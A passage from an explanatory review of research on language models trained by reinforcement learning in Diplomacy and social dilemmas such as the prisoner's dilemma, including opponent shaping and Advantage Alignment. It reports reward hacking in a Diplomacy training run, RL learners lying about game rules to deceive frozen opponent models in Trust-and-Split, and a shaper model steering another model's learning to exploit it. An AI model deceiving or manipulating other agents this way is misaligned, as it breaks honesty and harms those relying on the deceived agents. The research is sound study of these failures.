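Most work since DORA, Diplodocus and Cicero starts from general language models, which have learned a great deal about how people write and negotiate before they play. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the game in text, and found that a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish full games, including the messages between players, without fine-tuning. Larger models played best. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, which avoids comparing huge numbers of combinations. Their agent outperformed Cicero after training on 1.5% as much data.

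Reinforcement learning can still make these models behave oddly. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two training runs of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, in Diplomacy with messages. Training rewarded the model mainly for gaining centres, gave a small bonus for each message, and did not penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. The model's performance improved in only one of the runs.

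In the successful run, the habits that changed included speaking as Napoleon and switching languages mid-conversation. Yan and colleagues also found reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward in a way the designers did not intend. Some of what the model learned was more useful, since adding findings from the analysis to an untrained model's instructions raised its score by 14.2%. Better training scores do not show that the model would do well among people, who might react differently to an ally that speaks as Napoleon.

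### Whether human games are necessary

The games between the two DORA runs are still the strongest evidence for incompatible conventions, but part of DORA's difficulty with human-like players was a lack of skill. An earlier version, trained from scratch without the search for new orders, scored 3.5% among SearchBots. Its score rose to 8.0% after a short period of training with that search, and the full DORA scored 11.0%. The score should not have risen if self-play had only been taking the agent further from human conventions.

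The experts' comments fit both explanations. They criticised DORA for attacking too many neighbours and for expecting people not to retaliate, which suggests habits formed among its copies. They also saw poor defence and avoidable blunders when it played alone. Because of computing costs, the researchers had used a smaller network for the original seven-player agent than for the two-player one, and had done part of its training without the search for new orders.

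DORA and Diplodocus also differ in several other ways, including their starting networks and planning methods. A closer comparison is with a self-play agent that started from the human-imitating networks but had no penalty for departing from human play. It scored 15% in the mixed pool, about half of Diplodocus's score. Starting from human data was therefore not enough for that algorithm, and the penalty probably accounts for much of the improvement.

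This shows that human games are an effective remedy, though there may be others. DORA is only one self-play method, and the two runs compared had already reached different conventions. Its training doesn't favour the conventions that people use, so another run would be unlikely to find them by chance. But a method that trains an agent with many different partners, like fictitious co-play in Overcooked, might teach it to recognise an unfamiliar convention and adapt. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that such methods had not yet matched people in large cooperative games.

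To test directly whether data from human games is necessary, researchers could train many agents like DORA from separate starting points, train one more agent against all of them, and enter that agent in a tournament with people. If it did as well as Diplodocus, the human data would be unnecessary for the version of Diplomacy without messages. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because the training opponents might have been too similar to one another.

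The case for human data is much stronger when players can talk. Nothing in self-play steers agents toward English, so a person would not understand the language they invent, however good their tactics. The human data need not come from Diplomacy, however. *Richelieu* (2024) describes a language-model agent that improves itself without using games collected from human experts. The agent still starts from a model trained on human writing, so its results can show that expert games are unnecessary, but not that an agent could negotiate with people after learning only from itself.

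## Language models fine-tuned against tit-for-tat, other fixed strategies or another model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned a small language model to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, three other fixed strategies, and a second model that was learning at the same time. This game is much simpler than Diplomacy, where the number of players, moves and messages makes it hard to trace a model's habits back to its training opponents. They varied the reward as well as the opponent, because they mainly wanted to know whether rewards based on moral principles could change how a model plays.

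### The game in a prompt

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google that had already been trained to follow instructions. The payoffs were the same as in the example with the caps: 3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the other player.

The prompt showed these payoffs in a table and called the two choices action1 and action2. It did not mention cooperation, defection or the name of the game, which the model might have recognised from its earlier training. It also gave both players' moves in the previous round and asked which action would earn the most points. The model had to answer with only the action's name.

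The prompt covered only one earlier round, so the model could see just four histories. That is enough to learn tit-for-tat, but not to keep count of an opponent's defections. The prompt also did not include the opponent's rule or the number of rounds left.

The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds, training for 1,000 episodes each time. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They also penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour, much as the Diplomacy researchers kept their agents close to human play.

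### Four definitions of a good move

Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

- Game payoff is the number of points the model itself earns in the round.
- The norm penalty is −3 if the model defects after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The paper calls this reward deontological, after the branch of ethics that judges actions by whether they follow rules.
- Joint payoff is the sum of both players' points. The paper calls it utilitarian, after the view that the best action is the one with the best total consequences.
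- Payoff plus penalty adds the first two together, so the model earns its own points but loses 3 for defecting on a cooperator.

Any answer other than one of the two action names received a reward of −6. The prompt always told the model to get the highest score, even when the reward was based on something else. A model trained on joint payoff therefore had to learn to give up points that the prompt told it to pursue.

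The norm penalty depends on the opponent's move in the previous round, whereas the payoffs depend on its move in the current one. If the opponent cooperated last round but defects now, a model that also defects still receives the penalty.

### Results against tit-for-tat and a learning model

The reward made a large difference to what the model learned, and the opponent made a small one.

| Reward | After training against tit-for-tat | With a second learning model instead |
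|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | Defected | Similar |
| Norm penalty | Almost never defected on a cooperator, and mostly cooperated | Similar |
| Joint payoff | Reached mutual cooperation | Slightly more defection |
| Payoff plus penalty | Cooperated about half the time, and avoided defecting on a cooperator | Slightly more defection |

With the norm penalty, cooperating and defecting both earn 0 after an opponent's defection, yet the model came to prefer cooperating. This is probably because what it learned about responding to cooperation carried over. Training against tit-for-tat also gave the model little practice at responding to defection, since tit-for-tat cooperates regularly once the model does.

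The other three scripts moved at random, always defected or always cooperated. Tennant and colleagues plotted the model's moves during training against each, but did not analyse these results.

### Why tit-for-tat did not teach cooperation

In the first result in the table, a model trained to earn points against tit-for-tat learned to defect. This is surprising because, with these payoffs, cooperating with tit-for-tat is worthwhile once the next round counts for at least a third as much as the current one.

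Always defecting is not the best response to tit-for-tat, even in a game of two rounds that count equally. Defecting twice earns 4 + 1 = 5 points, while cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 4 = 7. Tennant and colleagues nevertheless describe defection as a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat.

A more likely explanation is that training rewarded each move only for the points it earned immediately, equivalent to a discount factor of 0. This is an inference, because the paper does not give a discount factor between rounds, but the training software supports it. The researchers used TRL, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a slightly earlier version, describes three training steps: the model responds to a prompt, the response receives a single number as its reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model. Here, each prompt described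 one round and each response was one move. Points from the next round would therefore be credited to the next move, rather than to the earlier move that led tit-for-tat to cooperate.

The library's discount factor applies only to the tokens (words or pieces of words) within a single response. It does not connect one response to the next, so its default value of 1 does not give weight to future rounds.

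Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), two of whom worked on the earlier study, make the same limitation explicit in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. The library's default version of PPO works only for contextual bandits, which are tasks where each choice brings its reward at once and does not affect what happens later. They had to write their own version to train the same Gemma model on whole games of 20 rounds. This makes it likely, though not certain, that the earlier study used the default version.

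The results also fit this. The table below gives the reward for a single move against tit-for-tat after each possible history. In each cell, the first number is for cooperating and the second for defecting.

| Model's last move | Tit-for-tat's last move | Tit-for-tat's move now | Game payoff | Norm penalty | Joint payoff | Payoff plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 or 4 | 0 or −3 | 6 or 4 | 3 or 1 |
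| Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0 or 1 | 0 or −3 | 4 or 2 | 0 or −2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 3 or 4 | 0 or 0 | 6 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Defect | Defect | Defect | 0 or 1 | 0 or 0 | 4 or 2 | 0 or 1 |

If only the current move counts, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating under game payoff, while cooperating always earns 2 more than defecting under joint payoff. The model learned to defect under game payoff and to cooperate under joint payoff.

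Training on payoff plus penalty is more informative. In any single round, the better move is to cooperate if tit-for-tat has just cooperated and defect if it has just defected, so the model should learn to copy its opponent's last move, which is tit-for-tat itself. Two players who copy each other cooperate forever if both have just cooperated, defect forever if both have just defected, and take turns defecting if only one has. Averaged over these four histories, each player cooperates half the time, which is close to what the model did. A model that gave future rounds enough weight would instead cooperate throughout, earning 3 points a round without incurring the penalty. The match doesn't prove that the model learned tit-for-tat, since a model that had only half learned to cooperate might also cooperate half the time.

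It seems less likely that the model failed to discover the benefit of cooperating, because that benefit is easy to find. Cooperating loses 1 point now and gains 3 in the next round, so a net gain of 2 points would appear even in random play, provided that training credited each move with the next round's payoff as well as its own.

The defection result is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can learn to cooperate by playing against an opponent that reciprocates. If training ignores the next round, tit-for-tat's retaliation doesn't change which move earns more.

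### What the opponent can still change

With single-move rewards, the best policy against any opponent is to defect under game payoff and to cooperate under joint payoff. The best policy under payoff plus penalty does not depend on the opponent either, because the penalty depends only on the history in the prompt. This could explain why replacing tit-for-tat with a learning model made so little difference.

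The opponent still determines which situations the model practises. If the opponent always defects, the norm penalty gives the model no incentive to cooperate, because it applies only when the model defects on a cooperator. If the opponent always cooperates, every defection is penalised, but the model never learns how to respond to a defector. A random opponent provides both situations about equally often. These differences follow from the definition of the reward, so they don't depend on the learning algorithm.

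Crediting each move with later rewards would make the opponent's reactions matter, but it can also give bad moves credit they don't deserve. In a 2026 funding proposal for research on cooperation between language models, Yves notes that a standard form of GRPO, a popular training method, applies a single score to every move in a game. A foolish defection in a game that otherwise went well then gets the same credit as the good moves around it. Yves is testing an alternative that credits each move only with the rewards from that point on.

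A longer horizon does not guarantee cooperation, especially when the opponent is learning too. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma on 20-round games, each to maximise its own total score. Each copy was updated after every game, and its training treated the other copy as part of an unchanging environment. Both ended up defecting and earned about 1 point each per round.

This does not conflict with the explanation for tit-for-tat, which reciprocates from the first game to the last. A learning opponent may not reciprocate at first, which pushes both players towards defection, as in self-play. To test the single-move explanation, researchers could train two copies of the same model against tit-for-tat, one with credit for the current move alone and the other with credit for the whole game, keeping everything else the same. If only the second copy cooperated, the difference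 in credit would be the cause.

### Unlearning defection

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish training. They trained the model on game payoff for 500 episodes, then switched to the norm penalty or joint payoff for another 500. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) call this "unlearning" in slides for a conference talk on the work.

The model began to cooperate after the switch, against both tit-for-tat and a second learning model. By the end of training, it cooperated less than models that had spent all 1,000 episodes on a moral reward. But it had received only half as much moral training, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to its selfish start. In later tests, it played much like the models that had trained only on moral rewards.

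The change was less steady with joint payoff than with the norm penalty. The moral reward varied a lot during the second half of training. The researchers think this happened because models generally learn more slowly from joint payoff.

The experiment shows that the model's behaviour could still change after 500 episodes of selfish training. The researchers changed the reward but kept the same opponent, so the experiment does not show whether new opponents alone would also have changed the behaviour.

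### From one game to four others

The next tests asked whether the models had learned something that applied beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Tennant and colleagues gave them four other games with two players and two actions, in the same prompt format but with different payoffs:

- In Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who tries it alone does worse than one who plays safe.
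- In Chicken, each player does best by being aggressive when the other gives way, but mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both.
- In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to go to the same concert but disagree about which one.
- In Defective Coordination, the players need to choose the same action, and they do best when both choose the one labelled as defection.

The researchers also changed the action names to action3 and action4 in the tests, so a model could not succeed just by repeating a name from training. They measured moral regret, the gap between the moral reward a model received and the most it could have received, and averaged the results over 50 test games and five training runs.

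Models trained with the norm penalty transferred better than those trained on joint payoff. On the joint-payoff measure, all the fine-tuned models did better in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, but worse in the other three games. The model trained on joint payoff still did better than the rest in most games, but it did especially badly in Defective Coordination because it nearly always cooperated, regardless of the payoffs or its opponent's last move.

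In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation always gives the higher joint payoff, so a model can maximise that payoff without calculating it. Training on this game therefore could not distinguish a model that compared totals from one that had simply learned to cooperate. The result on Defective Coordination, a game that can distinguish them, suggests that the model had simply learned to cooperate.

The norm penalty is an easier test in this respect because it forbids the same thing in every game, defecting on someone who has just cooperated, so a model can obey it without using the payoffs. A model that always cooperates never incurs the penalty. The joint-payoff model accordingly did about as well on this measure as the model trained to follow the norm, although it had never received the penalty. The better transfer of the norm-trained models may reflect the simplicity of the norm more than their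 understanding of the new games.

### New games, but not new kinds of partner

The test opponent moved at random, so these results show how the models performed in new games, but not how they would perform with different partners. A random player does not reward cooperation or punish defection. It also exploits a model that always cooperates less than a constant defector would.

Still, a random opponent reveals much of a model's policy, because it produces every history the model might need to respond to. The prompt contains only one previous round, so the model's choices after each history are enough to estimate how it would do against a simple script. The joint-payoff model cooperated almost regardless of the history. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would therefore do about as well against tit-for-tat as a model that had learned to reciprocate, but worse against a constant defector.

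The moral measures do not capture this difference. Constant cooperation scores perfectly on the norm penalty and gives the highest joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, even when the other player takes all the points. It may suit a model that should never harm a cooperative partner, but would serve poorly in one that has to protect its user's interests against a selfish opponent.

### Whether the models had learned an action or its name

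Another test casts doubt on how far the models understood the payoffs. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the names of the two actions at test time, the models' apparent morality reversed. A model that had seemed cooperative now tended to defect, because it kept following the action's name rather than its effect.

This also makes the successful tests with action3 and action4 harder to interpret. The names were new, but the lower-numbered action still stood for cooperation, as it had during training. A model could have learned only to choose the lower-numbered action and still appeared to transfer moral behavior to a new game.

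Swapping the action names before training had much less effect. When the researchers trained the model on game payoff against tit-for-tat, with action1 meaning defection and action2 meaning cooperation from the start, it cooperated only slightly more early on. The model could therefore learn to defect under either name, so the original defection result was not just a preference for the name action2. But the model may not have learned to recognise defection when the names later changed.

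This is a form of overfitting, and games against new opponents would miss it if the prompt stayed the same, because the model could still rely on the names. In their slides, Tennant and colleagues suggest training on a wider variety of prompts and games to improve transfer and robustness. One simple version would be to assign the names at random in every round, so that the model can identify each action only from the payoff table.

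### Pedagogical Games

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) followed up this work by examining which training games produce moral behaviour that carries over to other tasks. The researchers again fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards, using games described only in numbers, with no moral language. The models' harmful actions fell by up to 35% in interactive environments with content unrelated to the games.

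This happened only when the models had trained on repeated public goods games. In these games, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot, which grows before being split equally among everyone. Suppose four players have 10 points each and the pot doubles. If one player contributes all 10, the pot becomes 20 and everyone gets 5, so the contributor loses 5 points while the group gains 10. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20 points instead of 10.

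Training on pairwise reciprocity games, in which two players respond to each other's behaviour, did not transfer in this way. The repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat is one such game. Public goods games were not a reliable remedy for every model, because the complexity of the training game had to suit the model's capability.

One possible reason is that a short rule, such as copying the other player, works well in a two-player game but is less useful in a group. If one member contributes nothing, withholding one's own contribution punishes the other members too. A model may then have to pay more attention to how its actions affect everyone. But a public goods game also differs from a pairwise game in its payoffs and choices, so the larger group of training opponents may not have caused the improvement.

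Yves similarly reports that, as of the 2026 proposal, models trained on single decisions in two-player games had not carried their cooperation over to games with many players. The main test is GovSim, a simulation in which a group of language models must manage a shared resource without using it up. Yves plans to train models over several rounds, using a mixture of scripted opponents, learning opponents and self-play.

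## Language models fine-tuned against copies of themselves in social dilemmas

Two copies of Gemma that trained together on 20-round prisoner's dilemmas both learned to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in several larger models and in richer games, including one where the players talk. They then changed the learning rule so that the model accounted for how the other player would respond. In most runs with the new rule, the models learned to cooperate, and to stop cooperating with players who did not reciprocate.

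### Three games

All three games last 10 rounds. The first is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompt labels the actions A and B and doesn't name the game, because the models' training data probably includes discussions of it.

In the second game, item splitting, two players divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls each round. Each player values each kind of item at either 1 or 10 points apiece, and both can see all the values. They always value some items differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. The players state at the same time how many of each item they want. If their requests for an item add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, they share the 10 in proportion to their requests.

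Under this rule, a player gets more items by asking for more, whatever the other player does. If both ask for everything, each gets half, worth 82.5 points per round on average. If each item goes to the player who values it more, and items they value equally are split evenly, each player averages 127.5 points.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, has 10 coins and adds messages. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other player values each at 1, so neither knows what the coins are worth to them without learning the other's hand. Each player sends one free-form message before requesting coins. Both hands and both requests become public after the round, which exposes any lie.

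Suppose the players know each other's hands. A cooperator asks for all the coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one. Averaged over both hands, a player's points per round are as follows.

| Player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player always asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 25 |
| Always ask for everything | 52.5 | 27.5 |

Greed gains a player only 2.5 points and lowers the other player's score by 25. Cooperating with a player who reciprocates is therefore worthwhile if the next round counts at least a tenth as much as the current one.

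### Ordinary training leads to greed

The ordinary method was a multiplayer version of GRPO. It plays a group of games from the same random seed, so that the hands and item values match, and reinforces moves that led to more points than in the rest of the group. Points from later rounds also count, with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.96, so this training could credit a move for the reaction it produced, which training against tit-for-tat in the earlier study probably could not.

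Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against current copies of themselves. All became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores started above the level of mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before returning to it, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play.

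The models' cooperative habits from earlier training did not protect them, because a copy that always cooperates gives its opponent no reason to cooperate in return.

Models rewarded for the sum of both players' scores had the opposite fault, as they kept cooperating even with opponents that exploited them. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 49.9 points with their own copies, almost the maximum. Against models rewarded only for their own scores, they earned 17.5 points while their opponents earned 50.6.

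The usual training that turns a text predictor into an assistant can also make models less cooperative with their copies. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of released models before and after this training. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several dilemmas. When the number of past rounds the models could see rose from 2 to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 points in those fine-tuned on demonstrations, and 11 points in those trained further on preferences or rewards. Most of the change had therefore appeared by the demonstration stage.

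### What the same method learns against a frozen model

Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against fixed opponents in Trust-and-Split. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. In the average over three runs, the Qwen model began to exploit this opponent after about 50 training steps, and the gap between their scores then widened.

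The other opponent was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, also set to low reasoning effort. Exploitation began after about 150 steps. There was only one run because access to the opponent required a paid service that limited the number of requests.

Both learners made false claims about the rules. When the learner had scissors and the other player had rock, for example, it would say that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the other player should ask for fewer. The frozen models accepted such claims. In one conversation, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that its opponent might be deceiving it.

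In self-play, the same training method had produced models that reported their hands honestly and then asked for every coin. The opponent probably explains the difference. A greedy copy asks for every coin regardless of the message it receives, so lying to it gains nothing. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-120B changed their requests in response to messages, which made lying profitable. Both were frozen, so they could not learn from earlier games to distrust the learner.

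These experiments do not show how easily a learner could deceive the far more capable models of late 2026 or the same two models with more time to reason. Each learner also played the model it had trained against, so its success might depend on weaknesses specific to that model.

### Opponent shaping, from LOLA to model-free methods

Opponent shaping takes the other player's learning into account, which ordinary training does not. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced it with a method known as LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two players' policies, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase its expected return

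V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because the opponent learns from games against the agent. An agent that defects only in reply to defection makes cooperation more profitable for the opponent, whose next step then moves towards cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on small policies in a prisoner's dilemma where each player scores −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with −1.98 and 20.8% for pairs of ordinary learners.

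But LOLA accounts for only one learning step ahead, and it requires the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them. It must also calculate how a change in one player's parameters alters the other's learning step. According to Piche and colleagues, this computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for language models.

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) removed the need to know how the opponent learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats a series of episodes as one long game. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy and the shaping agent chooses its own policy for the next episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the shaping agent to maximise its total score over the series, so it can give up points early to steer the opponent and collect more later.

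What M-FOS learned depended on who filled the other seat. The scores below use the same payoffs as the LOLA experiment.

| Opponent | M-FOS | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The ordinary learner earned less than −2, the least it could have earned by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between defecting and an extortion-like policy. Extortion makes cooperation the opponent's best response while the extorter keeps most of the gain. Two M-FOS agents cooperated almost fully with each other, but only when training began against ordinary learners and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents.

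### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reduced opponent shaping to a small change in the usual learning rule. They assume that the other player tends to choose moves that bring it a higher return. The agent's replies affect that return, so the agent can make a move more or less attractive. It should act in a way that benefits the other player if that player's earlier moves helped the agent, and in a way that harms the other player if those moves hurt the agent.

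The rule uses advantages, which measure how much better a move turned out than the player could have expected in that situation. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage, A₁(t), is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

A₂(t) is the other player's advantage at the same step, and the bracket is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, which gives recent rounds the most weight. The number β sets the strength of the added term. When β = 0, the rule is ordinary reinforcement learning.

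Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and only one earlier round matters. Cooperating now takes 1 point from the agent and gives the other player 3, while defecting does the opposite. If the agent scored 2 points more than expected in the previous round, the bracket is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the added term for cooperating is 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 4.86.

| Agent's previous round | Move now | Own advantage | Other's advantage | Added term | Total |
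|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Cooperate | −1 | +3 | +4.86 | +3.86 |
| Better than expected | Defect | +1 | −3 | −4.86 | −3.86 |
| Worse than expected | Cooperate | −1 | +3 | −4.86 | −5.86 |
| Worse than expected | Defect | +1 | −3 | +4.86 | +5.86 |

The agent's own advantage alone would favour defection in every row. The added term reverses this after a good round and reinforces it after a bad one, so the agent learns to reciprocate both cooperation and defection. Duque and colleagues trained small networks on a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, and the networks learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. The researchers also proved that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two players' advantages.

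The coefficient β sets the strength of the added term. If it is small, agents still learn to be greedy. Piche and colleagues found that with a large β, agents could increase the term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers used β values of 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three games.

Duque and colleagues also prove a limit of the method: the added term vanishes when the players are already in a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the method has to lead the players towards reciprocity before they settle into constant defection.

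The formula also extends to larger groups. The version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds up the advantages of all the other players. Duque and colleagues had already tested the method in a seven-player game where players harvest apples, which stop growing back if the players take too many. On a scale where random play scores 0, their best agent scored 1.63 and the best other method scored 0.94.

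During training, the rule needs the other player's rewards as well as the agent's own. These are available in self-play, and the finished model doesn't need them, but an agent that kept learning among strangers would usually lack them. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to produce policy updates from an agent's own experience alone. Its training opponents were 40% copies of itself, 40% ordinary learners, and the rest constant cooperators and defectors. Later rounds added opponents trained to exploit it. The resulting rule had the highest average score in a tournament of small games, but Lee and colleagues did not apply it to language models.

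### Practising against past selves

For their main experiments, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment. The model played half of its games against its current version and half against earlier versions drawn from a buffer, much as AlphaStar's main agents divided their games between current and past players. Storing many versions took little space because training changed only a small set of added weights.

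They then removed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the average points per round over three runs when a model plays its own copy.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Item splitting | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No past selves | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No comparison between games with the same seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

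Training against past selves was essential in item splitting, where models trained without them became greedy, but it made little difference in the other two games. Past selves did not produce cooperation on their own, as the row without the added term shows.

### Cooperators, defectors and a learner trained to exploit it

Piche and colleagues tested the trained models against opponents not used in training. In the prisoner's dilemma and item splitting, the opponents were scripts that always cooperated or always defected. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so its cooperators were models trained on joint scores and its defectors were models trained on their own scores.

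In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated with cooperators and with their own copies. Against a defector, they lost points in the first round and then defected too. The results in the other games, averaged over eight runs, were less clear.

| Players | Item splitting | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment and its own copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
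| Advantage Alignment and a defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The score of 109.8 is about 86% of what full cooperation would earn in item splitting. Two greedy players already earn 65%, so the models achieved about three-fifths of the possible improvement over greedy play.

Part of the shortfall comes from failed runs. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs stayed at the greedy level. If those two scored 82.5 in item splitting, the other six averaged about 119, or 93% of full cooperation. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those the training program calculated for the same text. The mismatch led to bad updates, and the models often stopped following the required answer format.

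Failed runs also explain some, but not all, of the extra points the models took from cooperators. A purely greedy player earns 141.7 points, while the cooperator it plays against earns 68.3. Excluding two such runs leaves averages of roughly 131 for the models and 114 for the cooperators, so the successful models also seem to have taken somewhat more than an equal share from a player who never retaliated, whereas tit-for-tat would have cooperated throughout.

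The models protected themselves against defectors much more consistently. They earned almost as much as a defector would have in their place, and far more than an unconditional cooperator would have. A model without fine-tuning that was instructed to play tit-for-tat reciprocated in this way in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated less reliably in the other two games.

In the hardest test, which resembled the one for KataGo, Piche and colleagues froze each Advantage Alignment model and trained a new learner against it in Trust-and-Split. They used the same ordinary reinforcement learning method that had trained learners to exploit GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-120B. Over eight runs, the new learner came to cooperate because greed led to retaliation and earned it less. This is good evidence that the policy resists exploitation by ordinary reinforcement learning, though a learner with more training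 or a different method might still find a weakness, as later attackers did in Go.

In the tests, each Advantage Alignment model played its own copy, but there was no cross-play between Advantage Alignment models from different runs. Two models from different runs might both be willing to cooperate yet misread each other's messages or requests, as separately trained agents did in Hanabi, and then retaliate for what looked like greed.

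The method has also worked in only one family of language models. Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and began to produce malformed text. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the failure may be due more to those settings than to the method.

### Shaping another model for gain

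Garcia Segura and colleagues used opponent shaping for the opposite purpose. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS to language models. The players are two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it that learn on different schedules.

1. The two models play five games in a row, each of 20 rounds.
2. After every game, the opponent updates its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, to earn more for itself.
3. The shaper keeps the same policy for all five games. Its prompt contains the last pair of moves and a running count of every outcome so far, which lets it notice how the opponent is changing.
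4. After the fifth game, the shaper updates its policy to increase its total over all five.

The prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs from the example with the caps. In Chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and loses 5 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. In Matching Pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. The table gives average points per round over five runs, except for ordinary learners in Chicken, where the average is over ten.

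| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting almost every time while its opponent cooperated almost every time. No extortion strategy could earn this much against an opponent that responds well, because that opponent could guarantee itself at least 1 point per round by always defecting. In Matching Pennies, the opponent could likewise have averaged 0 by choosing at random. The shaper therefore succeeded by leading the opponent's learning away from a best response.

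Both models cooperated at a high rate at first. The shaper quickly lowered its rate, held it steady for a while at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly lowered it further. Because the opponent nearly always cooperated, it probably had little chance to learn that defecting would earn it more. When the opponent was less cooperative at the start, the shaper had to cooperate for longer before cutting back, but it still earned at least 3.95.

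The extra information in the prompt did not explain these results. An ordinary learner that could see the running counts for the current game still ended in mutual defection and averaged about 0 in Matching Pennies.

Shaping can also help both players. In Stag Hunt, where players get 4 points each for hunting together and 1 each for playing safe together, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 because most runs settled on the safe choice. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper alone received 6 points for mutual cooperation. The shaper led its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return. The opponent earned 2.86 instead of 1, even though its own payoffs had not changed.

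Whether shaping leads to cooperation or exploitation depends on the shaper's rewards and on its training opponent. ShapeLLM's opponents did not anticipate the shaper's learning, so it could profit from their mistakes. In Piche and colleagues' self-play, both sides used the same learning rule and learned to retaliate. M-FOS exploited ordinary learners but cooperated with another M-FOS agent.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper only with the opponent it had trained with, so the scores do not show how it would do against other opponents. Against one that always defects, for instance, a shaper could earn at most 1 point per round. Neither study paired a shaper with an Advantage Alignment model, so it is also unclear how a shaper would do against one. The shaper could not steer a model whose policy was frozen, but it might steer one that kept learning after deployment.

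## Prisoner's dilemma agents trained against a mixed pool of opponents

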